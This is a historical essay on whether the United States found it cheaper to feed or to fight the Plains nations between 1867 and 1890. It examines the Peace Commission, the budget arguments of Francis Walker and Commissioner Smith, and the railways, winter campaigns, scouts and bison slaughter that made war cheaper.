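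The commissioners' report discusses money in only a few sentences. The commissioners were answering people who thought Indians should be exterminated because they were savages. Leaving aside "the humanity of the suggestion", they replied that killing so many people would be very hard, and that anyone who cared about the expense should note that "it costs less to civilize than to kill." They meant this argument for readers unmoved by the others. They put the cost of one war at $30 million but gave no estimate for civilising anyone. Nor did they divide the $30 million among the roughly 140,000 people their two territories were to hold. It comes to about $214 each, enough to pay the Sioux treaty's allowance for a farmer for ten years. Their plan looked cheap because they expected to stop supplying clothing and food "in the course of a few years", once the nations could support themselves.

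The commissioners still supported taking the land for settlement. They wrote that they "earnestly desire the speedy settlement of all our territories" and that "the Indian must not stand in the way of this result." They objected to using falsehood and violence to achieve it. They even advised against forcing older hunters onto reservations at once, because force would bring war and waiting would soon have the same result: "A few years of peace and the game will have disappeared."

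It is also hard to know how many of the commissioners believed what they signed. Oman reports one historian's view that Taylor, a former preacher, wrote the text and talked the generals into signing it. Six months earlier, Sherman had been as ready to kill the Indians as to coax them away. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he accepted the argument from injustice. He could have accepted the argument from money without changing his mind about anything. His signature also adds less support than it seems to for the commission's estimates of what the war had cost.

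### The winter of 1867–68

The months after Medicine Lodge came close to testing the claim that feeding brings peace, and Orville Browning, the secretary of the interior, thought the results supported it. In an extract from his annual report, printed with the report of the Office of Indian Affairs, he wrote that the government fed more than 27,000 Indians that winter and that "not a single act of depredation or violence was reported." If the $300,000 that Congress voted in July 1867 had paid for all of this, the cost would have been about $11 a person.

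The National Park Service gives a less tidy account of the same winter. On 12 January 1868, twenty-five Cheyenne and Arapaho warriors attacked a government wagon train near the Cimarron Crossing in western Kansas and took supplies. Promised rations did not always arrive on time. Edward Wynkoop, by then the two nations' agent, said that many of their people were starving before food reached them in the spring.

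Taken literally, Browning's claim looks wrong, since somebody evidently reported the raid. He may have meant only that the people who were being fed had kept the peace. If so, the raid helps his case, because the men who attacked the train were hungry and took supplies. But peace was easier to keep in winter, because Plains warriors did most of their fighting when there was grass for their horses. Even the rumours that had alarmed the Army in early 1867 were of a war to begin in the spring. The bands from North Platte had also stayed quiet, and they were living on buffalo they had shot with the commission's ammunition.

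### Stopped supplies and the war of August 1868

In the spring the money ran out because Congress had not voted the sums that Browning's department asked for. Taylor had to stop the supplies and let the Cheyenne and Arapaho go back to hunting. The Senate did not approve the Medicine Lodge treaties until 25 July, nine months after the chiefs had signed them. The commissioners had said that the Cheyenne should have arms and ammunition for hunting. In June, however, a Cheyenne party attacked the Kaw, a Kansas nation with whom they had an old feud, and committed "a number of depredations" as they passed through white settlements, so the Indian Office held the weapons back. It relented in August, and Wynkoop gave the Cheyenne theirs on the 9th. He reported that he had never known them more contented and was sure there would be no trouble. At about the same time, or a few days before, some of their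 young men were killing settlers on the Saline and Solomon rivers; Oman puts the dead at fifteen.

Taylor first wrote that the withheld guns had set off the war, and then, within a page, that its "substantial cause" was a lack of appropriations. In his view, the hungry Cheyenne followed the buffalo close to both the Kansas settlements and their enemies the Kaw and Osage, when they were already angry about the guns. Oman also describes Cheyenne who were frustrated by late and withheld goods, but says the raiding party set out against the Pawnee, another old enemy. The Army took the simpler view that the Cheyenne and Arapaho had broken the treaty and should be punished.

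The treaty's text supported the Army. The Saline and Solomon lie well north of the Arkansas River, beyond the hunting grounds that the Cheyenne had kept, and the Cheyenne had promised not to harm white people anywhere. But the government had been slow to carry out its part, and President Johnson did not proclaim the treaty until 19 August, after the killings. Taylor's argument about hunger explains why the Cheyenne were on those rivers better than it explains what some of them did there, and the feuds with the Kaw and Pawnee had nothing to do with rations. Taylor did not excuse the raiders. He wanted those who kept fighting "punished with severity" and wanted Congress to cancel what the guilty were owed under the treaties.

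Browning and Taylor were both convinced that steady supplies would have kept the peace. Events fit their view, since peace held while there was food and war followed when there was none, but this is a single case, and the seasons changed along with the rations. The Lakota also complicate their view, because Taylor reported them "comparatively peaceable" that autumn, before the government had ratified or paid for their treaty. By then it had removed the forts that Taylor himself called a principal cause of their war.

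Many senators had agreed in July 1867 that peace was cheaper than war, but a year later Congress still did not fund it in time. Congress had to vote the money for beef in advance, to prevent a war that might not happen. Taylor saw this difficulty and asked that Congress vote funds for Indian affairs at least a year before they were needed. That autumn General Harney bought food, tools and building materials on his own authority to get the Lakota through the winter. Congress later made him account for the spending, and Sherman defended him.

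### The reversal at Chicago

The commission held its last meeting in Chicago in October 1868. Henderson was absent, and the southern Plains were at war. The members present asked Congress to treat their treaties as in force whether or not the Senate had ratified them, and to provide for the nations that settled on reservations. On Terry's suggestion, they also recommended that the government stop recognising tribes as "domestic dependent nations" and make no more treaties with them. They wanted soldiers to compel Indians to move to the reservations and wanted to end hunting outside them. Over Taylor's opposition, they voted to transfer the Indian Office to the War Department. They disbanded on 10 October.

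These resolutions are inconsistent. The treaties that the commissioners wanted Congress to honour included the right to hunt beyond the reservation, and the southern nations might never have signed without it. By the time Red Cloud signed the Fort Laramie treaty in November, the commission that drafted it had advised withdrawing one of its main promises.

On the transfer, however, the generals could draw much of their case from the January report, even though the commissioners had opposed the change in it. The commissioners admitted that agents had "pocketed the funds" and starved the people in their care, and that this had caused wars. They also praised the "proverbial integrity" of Army officers. They described two departments blaming each other for every mistake, and found that the government did not send its treaties to the officers who had to respect them. In 1866 Sherman had proposed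 to clear the Cheyenne and others from between the Platte and the Arkansas, and had asked whether any treaty forbade it. One did, but the commissioners could find no sign that anybody had told him. Sherman believed that a single department with soldiers at its command would act faster and stop the fighting sooner.

Taylor complained that his colleagues had repudiated their own unanimous recommendation of an independent Indian department. They had, but that recommendation was conditional. In its report, the Indian Peace Commission had advised giving the bureau to the War Department if the government meant to fight the Indians, and to a civil department if it meant to keep the peace. By October there was a war. However, the same report had suggested giving the Army only those nations that were continually hostile, and the commissioners now proposed to give it all of them, including the many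 that had been at peace throughout.

In the Office of Indian Affairs report that November, Taylor gave eleven reasons against transferring Indian affairs to the War Department. His most substantial reason, besides the costs he predicted, was that soldiers had started nearly all the recent wars. The Sioux war of the 1850s, as he had heard it, began over a cow that some Mormon emigrants had abandoned and some Indians had eaten. A lieutenant demanded the man who killed it, refused an offer of payment, and opened fire. The Indians killed him and his squad, and by Taylor's estimate the war that followed cost between $20 million and $40 million. Taylor also argued that officers had no training in farming or teaching, that military posts spread venereal disease, and that the War Department had already run Indian affairs for seventeen years without success. Some of this is one-sided. Colorado volunteers,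 rather than regular troops, carried out the Sand Creek massacre, a distinction that he and the other commissioners had drawn carefully in January. He conceded that the Interior Department had failed too. The most important failure in 1868 was that Congress did not pay on time, which moving the bureau would not have fixed.

Taylor used the cost argument more freely than anyone else on the commission, but he also saw that it could justify extermination. If might made right, he wrote, the government could take "the cheapest and nearest route" and exterminate the Indians by the sword or by starvation. Elsewhere in the report he suggested, with bitter irony, that anyone who wanted to do it cheaply should invite them to a feast and poison the beef. He therefore based his final case on the Indians' rights, and offered economy as a further reason to respect them.

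The dispute over the transfer went on for more than a decade, but Sherman did not wait for it to end. In his annual report for 1868 he described his policy as a "double process of peace within their reservations and war without". As his support for Harney suggests, he did not object to feeding people who stayed where the government put them. Taylor meanwhile sent Wynkoop and another agent to gather the peaceful bands around Fort Cobb, in Indian Territory, because he feared that the Army would punish them along with the guilty. Taylor dated his report 23 November. Four days later Custer attacked Black Kettle's Cheyenne camp on the Washita River. Black Kettle had survived Sand Creek and had signed the treaty at Medicine Lodge.

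## Francis Walker's budget case for rations, 1869–1875

Ulysses Grant became president in March 1869 and made something close to Sherman's "double process" the national policy. From that June, the Indian Office told its agents to settle Native people on reservations and help them farm, and it left the Army to deal with those who refused to go. In his first annual message, Grant wrote that settlers and Native people did not "harmonize well" and that one or the other would have to give way, but he objected to any system that "looks to the extinction of a race". Americans came to call this the peace policy. Much of the new money for it went to food, and critics ridiculed the government for feeding people who had recently fought it.

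Francis Walker answered these critics with the fullest version of the cost argument. Emmett (2021) describes him as the director of the 1870 census, head of the Indian Office in 1871–72 and later the first president of the American Economic Association. Walker made the argument in his annual report for 1872 and again, after leaving office, in an essay of April 1873. In the essay he separated two questions that he thought people confused: what to do about Native nations while they could still obstruct railways and settlements, and what to do for them afterwards. He applied the cost argument only to the first.

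### Sixty-four thousand people and three million dollars

In *The Indian Question*, the 1874 book that reprints the essay, Walker counted 64,000 of the country's roughly 300,000 Native people as "actually or potentially hostile". The largest groups were 20,000 in Montana, including the Blackfeet, the Assiniboine and some roving Sioux; 15,000 Sioux in Dakota; 9,000 Apache in Arizona; and 7,000 Kiowa, Comanche, Cheyenne and Arapaho near the Texas border. Only about 7,000 people, mainly Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, belonged to bands that had raided in the past year. Walker was counting people who could do damage, whether or not they were hungry. He left out the nations that settlers had already surrounded, the Army's allies, such as the Pawnee and the Crow, and many people in Colorado, Utah, Nevada and southern California who he expected would sink into misery "without a single heroic effort".

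Every five to seven days, some 20,000 Sioux collected flour and live cattle at the agencies. This cost $1.5 million a year, or $75 a person, about 20 cents a day. A soldier cost $1,000 a year, as much as feeding thirteen Sioux. Food for other nations, especially in the Southwest, cost about $1 million more. Together with some smaller increases, this spending raised the cost of the whole Indian service from $4 million a year in 1866–68 to $7 million. Walker attributed only the extra $3 million to the peace policy. More than half of the earlier $4 million was payment the government owed for land, and the rest covered the service's general expenses.

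Walker described the $3 million as the difference between average annual spending in 1869–72 and in earlier years, but the difference in his own table is smaller. Spending averaged $6.2 million in 1869–72, compared with $4.0 million in 1866–68 and $3.5 million in 1861–68, so the increase was $2.2 million or $2.7 million, depending on the starting period. His figure fits 1869, 1871 and 1872, when spending was over $7 million each year, but spending in 1870 was only $3.4 million, which lowers the average. The error weakens his own case because it overstates the cost of the peace policy.

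### What a general war would cost

Walker compared the $3 million with the cost of a war to subdue all the nations on his list. He thought this could not be computed "within a hundred millions of dollars", but expected it to come close to what the Union spent in its costliest year of the Civil War. Judging by the Army spending figures in the 1890 census, that would be at least several hundred million dollars. He relied mainly on the Peace Commission's estimate of $30 million for the Cheyenne war, which he described as a contest with perhaps 4,000 people. He added that five wars with the Sioux, Cheyenne and Navajo since 1852 had cost far more than $100 million. Each had aimed only to make one nation accept a single demand, and most had achieved less.

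Scaling up the $30 million cost of the Cheyenne war by population gives much too high a figure for a war against 64,000 people. If the $30 million had paid for a war against only 4,000 people, a war against sixteen times as many would cost $480 million, or $240 million if the Army faced half of them at once, the most Walker expected. But the Arapaho, Kiowa, Comanche and many Lakota also fought in the Cheyenne war, so the Army was fighting far more than 4,000 people.

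His total of $100 million for past wars is also uncertain. Taylor's highest estimates for the Sioux war of the 1850s and the Cheyenne war add up to $80 million. At least $20 million would then have to come from three wars for which Taylor gave only "several" or "many" millions. Even if the total is right, it averages a little more than $6 million a year over the sixteen years from 1852 to 1867. That is about twice the cost of the peace policy, a much smaller gap than a comparison of $100 million with $3 million suggests.

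### The break-even war cost

A war is a single large expense and feeding is a yearly one, so comparing them requires some arithmetic that Walker did not do. The break-even war cost is the price of a war at which fighting once costs the same as feeding for as long as feeding is needed. It equals the sum that the government would have to invest today to pay for all the food. If feeding costs *A* dollars a year for *n* years, and money earns interest at a yearly rate *r*, then:

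break-even war cost = *A* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)] ÷ *r*

If the feeding never ends, this simplifies to *A* ÷ *r*. At 5 per cent interest, $3 million a year for ever is worth $60 million today, and $3 million a year for ten years is worth about $23 million. The table repeats the calculation for $2.2 million, the low figure from Walker's accounts, and for $4.8 million, the cost of feeding all 64,000 people at the Sioux rate of $75.

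| How long feeding lasts | At $2.2 million a year | At $3 million a year | At $4.8 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $6 million | $8 million | $13 million |
| 10 years | $17 million | $23 million | $37 million |
| 20 years | $27 million | $37 million | $60 million |
| For ever | $44 million | $60 million | $96 million |

If a general war would have cost more than $100 million, feeding was cheaper in every case shown. If the government could have ended all resistance for $30 million, feeding at $3 million a year was cheaper only if it lasted less than about fourteen years. If war would have cost $10 million, feeding would have become more expensive in less than four years. Walker's case therefore depends on two guesses, the cost of the war and the number of years of feeding. A small change in the yearly cost of rations matters much less than either.

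The calculation understates the cost of both war and the peace policy. It assumes that the government could stop buying food after a victory, but the government had kept feeding the Navajo after defeating them. Walker's $3 million for the peace policy also excluded the troops who kept people on the reservations.

### Waiting for the railways

In his 1872 report as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Walker called it a sober view that war would be impossible within three years. He expected the most powerful Native nations to be helpless and at the government's mercy by then. If rations were needed to keep the peace for only three years, they would be cheaper than any war that cost more than about $8 million. That threshold is well under a third of the Peace Commission's figure for the Cheyenne war, so Walker's forecast supported the policy even if he had greatly exaggerated the cost of fighting.

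He gave military reasons for the date. The Union Pacific already crossed the Plains south of the Sioux, and crews were building the Northern Pacific to the north of them. Troops could march from both lines and crush the Sioux between them, while trains carried other soldiers along the northern line to cut off escape into British territory. Walker thought the new railway would by itself solve "the great Sioux problem". Farther south, he expected new lines to quadruple the Army's striking force and scattered mining camps to grow into settlements that could defend themselves.

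Walker also used this forecast to answer critics who said the government was only "temporizing", or putting off a problem. He agreed that it was. As Commissioner of Indian Affairs, he argued that delay is cowardly when an evil is growing and imprudent when nobody can show that it will pass, but that when the evil is diminishing with time, "temporizing may be the highest statesmanship." By "evil" he meant the resistance of Native nations to railways and settlement, which he attributed to their "reasonable apprehension" that both would destroy their existence as nations and their means of living.

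Waiting also protected the settlers. Tens of thousands lived within reach of an attack, often alone in remote valleys, and no warning could have reached them in time. Walker wrote that at least 100,000 soldiers would be needed to form a line behind which settlement could keep spreading as it had. At $1,000 each, they would have cost $100 million a year. He doubted that even such a line would give families and investors the confidence that peace had given them. By keeping the peace, the rations helped settlers and railway builders advance. That advance would leave the Sioux unable to fight, and the rations would no longer be needed.

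The plan also depended on the tribes not seeing where it led. Walker wrote that the Sioux, Kiowa, Cheyenne and Comanche could still put 8,000 warriors in the field, and that they would surely fight at once if they understood how completely the government would soon surround and disarm them, and how strictly it would then enforce its demands. He saw no "savor of treachery" in the government's "biding its time", because it was only leaving them with an illusion they already had. This defense is weak, because the government had encouraged the illusion by signing a treaty at Fort Laramie that closed the Powder River country to white settlers for as long as the Lakota chose.

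### Was it blackmail?

Walker used his critics' word himself. He wrote that paying "blackmail to insolent savages" was "simply what it amounts to", and he told a story that made the policy look as bad as possible. Early in 1872 many northern visitors came to the Red Cloud agency, near Fort Laramie, where the government fed Lakota who had made peace. As the visitors were leaving for their summer hunt, some of them robbed and murdered a rancher named Powell. At two councils, civil and military officials demanded that the chiefs hand over the killers. The chiefs regretted the murder but said that the killers were not their people and that they had no power to arrest them. The government sent no troops after the killers and went on issuing rations.

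Walker told readers who found this policy humiliating that questions of dignity arise only between equals. He argued that the proudest man will climb a tree to escape a bear, and that with "wild men", as with wild beasts, the only question was whether it was easier and safer "to fight, coax, or run". His reply depends on a contempt for Native people that appears throughout the essay.

In his annual report as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Walker admitted that it looked "hopelessly illogical" to spend most on the nations that had behaved worst. He answered the charge of blackmail by comparing the government to a citizen who hands a highwayman his whole purse to save his life, but gives a deserving beggar only what he can spare. The comparison justifies paying a robber once, but the Sioux came back every week. A man who meets the same robber every week has good reason to fight, unless he expects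 the robber to be disarmed soon. Walker expected the Sioux to lose their power to fight soon, so this answer also depended on his forecast.

The more serious complaint was that feeding people who raided would teach them to raid. Walker accepted that if this were true, the government should call back its exposed settlers and fight the war to a finish, whatever it cost. But he found no "scintilla of evidence" for it and wrote, without giving figures, that reports of robberies and murders on the frontier had declined steadily for three years.

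Walker's own account of the southern Plains weakens this defence. As Commissioner of Indian Affairs, he wrote that the government had supplied everything the Kiowa and the Quahada Comanche needed, and that they had kept raiding Texas even though they were not hungry and had no recent grievance. He recommended that the Army punish them severely if they did not stop. He may have overstated how well the government fed them, since their 1867 treaty promised no rations, and in that case the government had never properly tried his policy on them. But if his account is right, food did not keep them at peace.

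Like Sherman, Walker relied on the reservation to combine food with punishment, since the Army could strike any party outside it without going to war with the whole nation. He cited General George Crook's recent campaign against the Apache in Arizona and called such operations "discipline" rather than war. He also approved of the results of much worse violence. In a footnote he called Colonel Baker's attack on a Piegan camp in Montana "utterly revolting", then added that no punishment had ever had quicker or more lasting good effects. His case against fighting was mainly that it cost too much, so it gave him no reason to object to an inexpensive massacre that achieved its purpose.

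Army officers also complained about who received food. In 1871 General Philip Sheridan wrote that the government had repaid the good conduct of the Arikara, a friendly farming people on the upper Missouri, with "neglect and starvation". He thought they deserved help more than any other Native people in the country. Walker quoted him alongside an agent's 1838 report that called the Arikara notorious murderers and the Sioux the friendliest of nations. The two had since changed places, and most of the government's food was going to the Sioux. Sherman too accepted the issuing of rations on reservations, so the Army's leaders seem to have objected less to feeding Native people than to neglecting friendly nations and failing to punish raiders.

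### What the government would still owe

Walker thought the government's obligations would outlast the danger. In his 1872 report as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, he wrote that Native people had originally owned the whole continent, so every nation the government confined to a smaller reservation was entitled to an endowment as a right, not as charity. He added that settlement had destroyed the game these nations lived on, so the United States also owed them a substitute. The country, he wrote, was growing richer by hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Indian was "poorer by a large part of the little that he has". Neither claim depends on a nation's ability to fight, so both would apply to the Arikara as much as to the Sioux, and to the Sioux even after they had lost their power.

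Walker held that Native people could not stop the settlement of the continent and "must yield or perish". He wanted the government to forbid them to leave their reservations without permission, arrest those who did, and make them learn to work. In London, The Spectator scorned Walker's report on 28 December 1872. It remarked that the Indian was to have greater privileges than a newly arrived foreigner once he was completely dependent in "a prison without walls", and was to be crushed if he broke out.

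Walker saw that a moral claim would be worth little if Congress had to vote the money every year. Congress had stopped making treaties in March 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for promises that only the Senate had approved. Walker complained that Congress had put nothing in their place. He proposed to turn what the government owed each nation into a capital fund, invest it in trust, and pay the nation the income. This would put the money "out of the reach of accident or caprice", whereas yearly grants depended on "the humor of Congress". He thought that a much smaller assured income would do more good than larger sums voted each year.

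Some nations already had such funds. The government owed the Cherokee more than $1.7 million for land and other claims, and every year it paid the interest to their own treasurer, who spent it under the direction of their national council. In all, about 80,000 people shared trust funds of about $10 million, which Walker expected to earn 5.5 per cent, or about $7 a person each year. He thought they could raise this to about $20 by selling more of their land.

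Most other nations had treaties that promised goods and services for a fixed number of years, and Walker described how such a treaty could fail. In his example, the government agrees to provide teachers, blacksmiths, millers and a wagon maker for fifteen years. The men try ploughing, find it exhausting and go back to hunting, while the government keeps paying for shops that hardly anyone uses. By the time the game is gone and they come to the agency hungry and ready to learn, the fifteen years are nearly over. Congress then removes the nation from its list, having met the treaty's terms but left the people with nothing. Payments still due under these limited treaties came to $15.8 million, with an average of about seven years left to run.

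The endowment plan had two large weaknesses. At 5.5 per cent, the government would have needed an endowment of about $27 million to pay for the Sioux ration of $1.5 million a year, almost as much as the Peace Commission's figure for the Cheyenne war. The $20 a person that Walker considered ample would have covered little more than a quarter of a $75 ration, so it could support only people who already fed themselves. He also meant to raise the money by selling the parts of the reservations that Native people would no longer need once they gave up hunting, so they would have paid for much of their own compensation with the land they had left.

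### Commissioner Smith's verdict

Edward Smith, who became commissioner in 1873, declared the policy a success. He wrote in the Office of Indian Affairs' *Annual report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, for the year 1874* that six years of feeding had "taken the fight out of" the Sioux. That summer Custer had led an expedition into the Black Hills, in the western part of the Sioux reservation, and many Sioux saw this as a breach of their treaty. The bands that had never signed it tried to start a war. By Smith's account, their relatives at the Missouri River agencies refused to risk losing their coffee, sugar and beef. Soldiers also camped safely at the Red Cloud and Spotted Tail agencies, where fighting men outnumbered them by ten or twenty to one. Smith took this as proof that "it is cheaper to feed than to fight wild Indians."

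The episode is better evidence that feeding brought peace than anything Walker had offered, because bands that lived at the agencies responded differently to the same provocation than bands that mostly stayed away. It is still weak evidence, since the people most willing to fight were also the least likely to settle at an agency. Smith's example showed that people who depended on rations would put up with an intrusion they had earlier been ready to resist, but it did not involve any costs.

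The same report contradicts Walker on whether leniency encouraged raids. The Army was then at war with the Comanche, the Cheyenne and many of the Kiowa, and Smith blamed this largely on "mistaken leniency". For years the government had threatened to punish raids on Texas, but after each new raid it only repeated the threat. The raiders had grown "bold and defiant", though white thieves who stole their horses had also helped to bring on the war. The Office of Indian Affairs had approved claims of nearly $1 million for damage these nations had done in five years. That adds about $200,000 a year to the cost of peace, too little to change the break-even calculation. But Walker had said that the government ought to fight if forbearance encouraged raids, and Smith, his successor, believed forbearance had encouraged them on the southern Plains.

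Smith, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, came close to calculating a break-even point in the Office of Indian Affairs' *Annual report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, for the year 1875*. He wrote that the cost of fighting a small part of the Sioux in 1862, invested at 7 per cent, would support the whole people "for all time". He did not say what the 1862 war had cost, but he put the yearly cost of supporting the Sioux, beyond what their treaty required, at $1.25 million. A fund of about $18 million would cover that with interest at 7 per cent. He also thought that if the 1875 rush of gold miners into the Black Hills had come five years earlier, it would have started a war costing at least $50 million, nearly three times as much as the fund. He concluded that it was "far better to feed and temporize and parley" until the government could compel obedience.

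Smith also wrote that the government could now reduce its forces in Arizona, and that half of them cost more in one year than the Indian Office had spent on the territory's Apache in four. But he credited the peace there to the War and Interior departments together, and it had followed Crook's campaign, so it does not show what food alone could have done.

Smith thought that feeding had succeeded, but he did not want it to go on for long. In the 1875 report of the Office of Indian Affairs, he wrote that a few years of rations were enough to make any nation unwilling to fight. After that, he wrote, feeding people who made no progress towards supporting themselves was "simply a waste". He doubted that Congress would pay for many more years, because Americans disliked paying taxes to support "idlers". The $1.1 million that Congress had voted for Sioux food was already too little to supply bread,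 meat, coffee and sugar. He wanted to make people work for their rations and wrote of the "moral suasion of hunger".

Smith also wrote that if the Sioux could support themselves, they would have every right to demand that white people leave the Black Hills alone. But one season without rations would starve them, so "they cannot, therefore, demand to be left alone", and the government could ask for something in return for its help. He recommended that Congress offer a fair price for the hills and use part of the payment to replace the free rations. He acknowledged that the Army might have to force the bands under Sitting Bull, which had never signed a treaty, to settle. He did not expect much of a fight, and on 1 November 1875 he told his superiors that these bands could not put three hundred men in the field.

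## How fighting became cheap, 1868–1890

Smith was badly wrong about the three hundred men. Less than eight months later, on 25 and 26 June 1876, Lakota and Cheyenne warriors killed 268 soldiers, officers and others at the Little Bighorn River in Montana. According to Barksdale (2026), 210 of them were in the five companies with Custer. Sioux had left the agencies to join the bands that had never signed a treaty. In a chapter of its report called *The Sioux War*, the Indian Office blamed the invasion of the Black Hills and short rations.

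Yet by the following May most of the victors had surrendered, and the Army that beat them was much smaller than the one that had failed in the 1860s. Legends of America's *The Army In The Indian Wars, 1865-1890* puts the Army's strength at about 57,000 men in 1867, half that in 1876, and about 26,000 for the rest of the period. Many of the 57,000 were occupying the defeated South, so the western force shrank by less than these totals imply, but it did not grow. In 1879 the secretary of war reported that many of the 25,000 men the law allowed him were unavailable for field service.

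Historians disagree about how much the Army improved. Franklin (2010), in *Sherman's Lieutenants*, cites Robert Utley's view that the Army never found a creative approach to Plains warfare and Robert Wooster's view that it never had a consistent doctrine for such warfare. Paul Hedren, a historian of the Sioux war, thinks it adapted quickly. Fighting became cheaper partly because of new methods, but more because of changes that would have helped almost any army.

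### Railways

Railways let a small army cover a large territory. In July 1877 the Army sent soldiers from Wyoming to Omaha and Chicago to deal with railway riots. By the end of August, according to the National Park Service, five of the companies it had sent were back and preparing to march against the Nez Perce, who were fleeing east from Idaho and Oregon. When that war ended, four hundred of General Oliver Howard's men took a steamer down the Missouri to Omaha. The National Park Service's *Nez Perce Summer, 1877* describes them boarding Union Pacific cars for the West Coast the next day.

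But a train could carry troops only as far as the track. The Northern Pacific, on which Walker had relied, stopped at Bismarck, on the Missouri, after the financial panic of 1873 and did not cross Montana until the early 1880s. Custer's regiment left its fort near Bismarck on 17 May 1876 and needed more than five weeks to reach the Little Bighorn, with steamboats bringing supplies up the Yellowstone. In November 1890, when the Army ordered troops to the Pine Ridge agency in South Dakota, they travelled most of the way by rail and arrived within about three days.

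### Winter attacks on food and horses

A Plains village could outrun cavalry in summer, but in winter its ponies were thin, snow covered the grass, and families stayed for weeks in sheltered valleys. Army horses could still march because they ate grain from the wagons. According to the U.S. Army Center for Military History's *1850-1899 Official Indian Wars of the United States* (2020), Sheridan began winter campaigning in 1868 to locate bands that his troops had been unable to find.

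Custer's attack on Black Kettle's camp on the Washita that November was the first large success. His men burned the lodges and the winter's food, shot about 875 horses and mules, and took 53 women and children prisoner. Custer reported 103 warriors killed, but Cheyenne accounts give far fewer men and include women and children among the dead. The Army lost 21 men. At Walker's figure of $1,000 a year per soldier, a month's upkeep for Custer's force of about 800 cost less than $70,000. The whole winter campaign cost much more, because several other columns were in the field and lost many horses.

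In 1874 Sheridan used the same method on a larger scale against the Comanche, Kiowa and Southern Cheyenne in the Red River War. EBSCO's *Red River War* describes his plan to use five independent columns, so that a band escaping one was likely to meet another. In September Colonel Ranald Mackenzie surprised a large camp in Palo Duro Canyon, in the Texas Panhandle. The people fled with almost no casualties, but Mackenzie burned their tipis and stores and, according to NPS History, killed 1,400 captured ponies. Troops fought 25 engagements between August and December, but in none were casualties heavy enough to decide the war. Families without food or shelter began walking to the agencies to surrender.

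Winter attacks could also fail. In March 1876 Colonel Joseph Reynolds burned a Northern Cheyenne and Lakota village on the Powder River, but the warriors recovered most of their horses, and 66 of Reynolds's men suffered frostbite. Mackenzie did more damage that November, when he destroyed the Northern Cheyenne village of Dull Knife and Little Wolf in the Bighorn Mountains. The survivors walked through the snow to Crazy Horse's Oglala camp, which had little to share. Crazy Horse surrendered in May 1877.

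### Native scouts

Daniel Wells had complained in Utah that hunting raiders took too much time and money. Scouts who knew the country reduced that expense. In 1866 Congress let the Army enlist up to a thousand scouts at a cavalryman's pay. Osage scouts led Custer to the camp on the Washita, and Tonkawa scouts helped Mackenzie find the camp in Palo Duro Canyon.

These men had their own reasons to enlist. The Crow had been losing land to the Lakota for decades, and in 1873 they asked the government to act against Lakota who were entering their reservation. Such rivalries had made it impossible to buy peace from everyone at once, but they also gave the Army allies. Defeated peoples supplied scouts too. In August 1877, months after the last large Lakota surrenders, Sheridan ordered 250 Sioux scouts to join the pursuit of the Nez Perce.

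Scouts could find a village, but officers did not always listen to their reports about it. Crow and Arikara scouts told Custer that the camp on the Little Bighorn was larger than he thought, and he attacked it anyway.

### Settlement

The population of Kansas grew from about 107,000 in 1860 to nearly a million in 1880, and that of Nebraska from 29,000 to 452,000. Settlers farmed the river valleys where bands had wintered, and the army could get grain and wagons from towns closer to the fighting. By the late 1870s, a Cheyenne party could no longer cross western Kansas without someone telegraphing its position.

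Settlement made war cheaper only where it became dense, as it did on the central Plains. Thinly spread settlers made war more expensive, because each ranch or mine was one more place to guard. Commissioner of Indian Affairs Walker had expected the mining camps of the southern territories to become "self-protecting communities" by about 1875, but in 1886 the Army was still posting soldiers at ranches, mines and waterholes in Arizona.

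### The end of the bison

The nations that could fight longest were those that could feed themselves without agency rations. Scott Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, estimates that North America had 25–30 million bison in the sixteenth century and that 10–15 million were left on the Plains when commercial hide hunting began in the early 1870s. All estimates for years before the 1880s are rough because they rely on travellers' impressions and on how many animals the grass could support. The number left at the end of the 1880s is much better known. William Hornaday, a zoologist who wrote to ranchers, officers and hunters across the West, counted about 1,100 bison on the whole continent at the start of 1889. Only 85 of them were living wild and unprotected in the United States.

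The bison herds had been declining for decades before the hide hunters came, because of drought, competition with horses for winter grass, and the robe trade, in which Native hunters took part. Then, around 1871, tanners in Europe learned to turn bison hides into strong industrial leather, and hunters could sell a skin taken in any season. Richard Dodge, an Army officer, estimated that hunters killed about 4.4 million animals on the southern Plains in 1872–74, more than 3 million of them killed by white hunters. The southern herd was nearly gone by 1878. Hunters destroyed the northern herd between about 1880 and 1883, as the Northern Pacific reached its range.

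Senior officers welcomed the slaughter of the buffalo. In May 1868 Sherman wrote to Sheridan that Indians would go to the Republican River as long as the herds were there, and suggested inviting English and American sportsmen to kill all the buffalo. In 1881 Sheridan wrote that he would be glad to learn that the whole northern herd was dead. The civilian secretary of the interior, Columbus Delano, whose department was responsible for feeding these nations, also wrote that he would not seriously regret the buffalo's disappearance, given its effect on the Indians. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect the animals, but Grant let it lapse without signing it.

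Historians dispute how much this encouragement mattered. David Smits (1994), in *The Frontier Army and the Destruction of the Buffalo*, collected evidence that officers gave hunters ammunition and protection and that soldiers shot bison themselves. He concluded that the Army played a central part. The best-known evidence against the Army is a speech in which Sheridan supposedly urged the Texas legislature to reward the hunters with medals, but it is poor evidence because it comes from a hunter's memoir published more than thirty years later. William Dobak (1996), in *Killing the Canadian Buffalo*, showed that bison also vanished north of the border, where no army was fighting the Plains nations. Taylor's trade figures also point to European demand for leather as a cause.

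Commercial hunters would probably have destroyed the buffalo herds without any help from the Army. The government contributed mainly by letting them do it. Officers made little effort to stop hunters from entering the country south of the Arkansas, where the southern nations had kept the right to hunt. In June 1874, Comanche, Cheyenne and Kiowa warriors attacked the hunters' post at Adobe Walls, starting the Red River War.

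The dates also limit what the loss of the bison can explain. It coincided with the defeat of the southern nations in 1874–75, but the northern herd was still large during the Great Sioux War, and Sitting Bull's people could live off it without government beef. According to North Dakota Studies' *The Battle of the Rosebud and the Little Big Horn*, a large village still had to move every two to five days to find game and grass, so the force that defeated Custer could not stay together for long. Sitting Bull took his followers to Canada in 1877. By 1881 there was too little left to hunt there, and hunger brought him back to surrender at Fort Buford, in Dakota, without another campaign.

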